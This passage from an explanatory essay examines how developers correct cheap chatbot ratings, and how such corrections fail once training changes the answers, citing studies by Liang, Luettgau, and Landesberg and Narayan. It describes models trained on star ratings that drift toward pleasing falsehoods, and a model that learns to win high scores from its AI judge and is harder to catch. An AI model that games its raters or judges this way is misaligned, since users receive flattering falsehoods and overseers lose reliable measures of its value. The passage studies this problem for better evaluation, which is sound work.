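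Selecting only disputed answers is riskier, because raters who share a bias don't disagree. If every rater likes a flattering answer, it never reaches an expert. Selecting by stakes doesn't depend on disagreement, and a language model can grade the stakes, as one did for Luettgau and colleagues. But the grader can miss high stakes, because a question about a headache may look trivial. Checking a small random sample of the remaining answers would show how much the selection misses.

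### Corrections that training breaks

A developer fits a correction to the relationship between cheap ratings and actual value in the answers available at the time, but training then changes the answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nine in ten five-star answers are sound and worth 1, while the tenth is a pleasing falsehood worth −1. A correction based on stars would value a five-star answer at 0.8. If training for stars makes half of the five-star answers pleasing falsehoods, their true average falls to 0, but the correction still gives 0.8.

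Liang and colleagues' results show how large this error can be. People gave the two chatbots almost equal immediate ratings, but the actual values of their advice differed by 0.59. A correction fitted to the hindsight-trained chatbot's star ratings would therefore have overrated the other chatbot by about that much. A correction that also accounted for whether the chatbot's claims were true might have done better, but somebody would have had to check them.

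Training breaks the surrogate index's comparability assumption. An expert at the platforms' workshop described a similar failure. Past experiments may show that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If a company then notifies everyone every seven days, activity on day 7 goes up but no longer predicts much about day 60.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested whether a correction carries over from one model to another. They learned how a cheap AI judge's scores related to the verdicts of GPT-5, which cost 16 times as much, and applied this correction to five versions of a chatbot. With GPT-5 scoring only 5% of the answers, they ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost. The correction worked for a near-copy of the original, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. But it overrated a deliberately unhelpful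 version by 0.31, a large error given that their example of a model's value is 0.72.

The test used GPT-5's judgements as the standard, so it doesn't show that corrected scores would match people's judgements. A deliberately unhelpful model also differs from one that has learned to get high ratings from its judge. The latter could be harder to catch because its answers may resemble good ones more closely.

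Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a few costly ratings for each new model and checking whether the correction is still right on average. If it isn't, the developer should refit it or stop relying on the corrected scores. Passing the check doesn't prove that individual scores are right, since flattering answers that score too high can cancel out blunt ones that score too low.

In the invented example, a developer would need about 73 follow-up ratings, or $1,460, for each new version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3. The delay may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Liang and colleagues' training runs typically took one or two days, while a follow-up like Luettgau and colleagues' takes two or three weeks, so the developer would have to either pause training or find out afterwards that the correction had failed.
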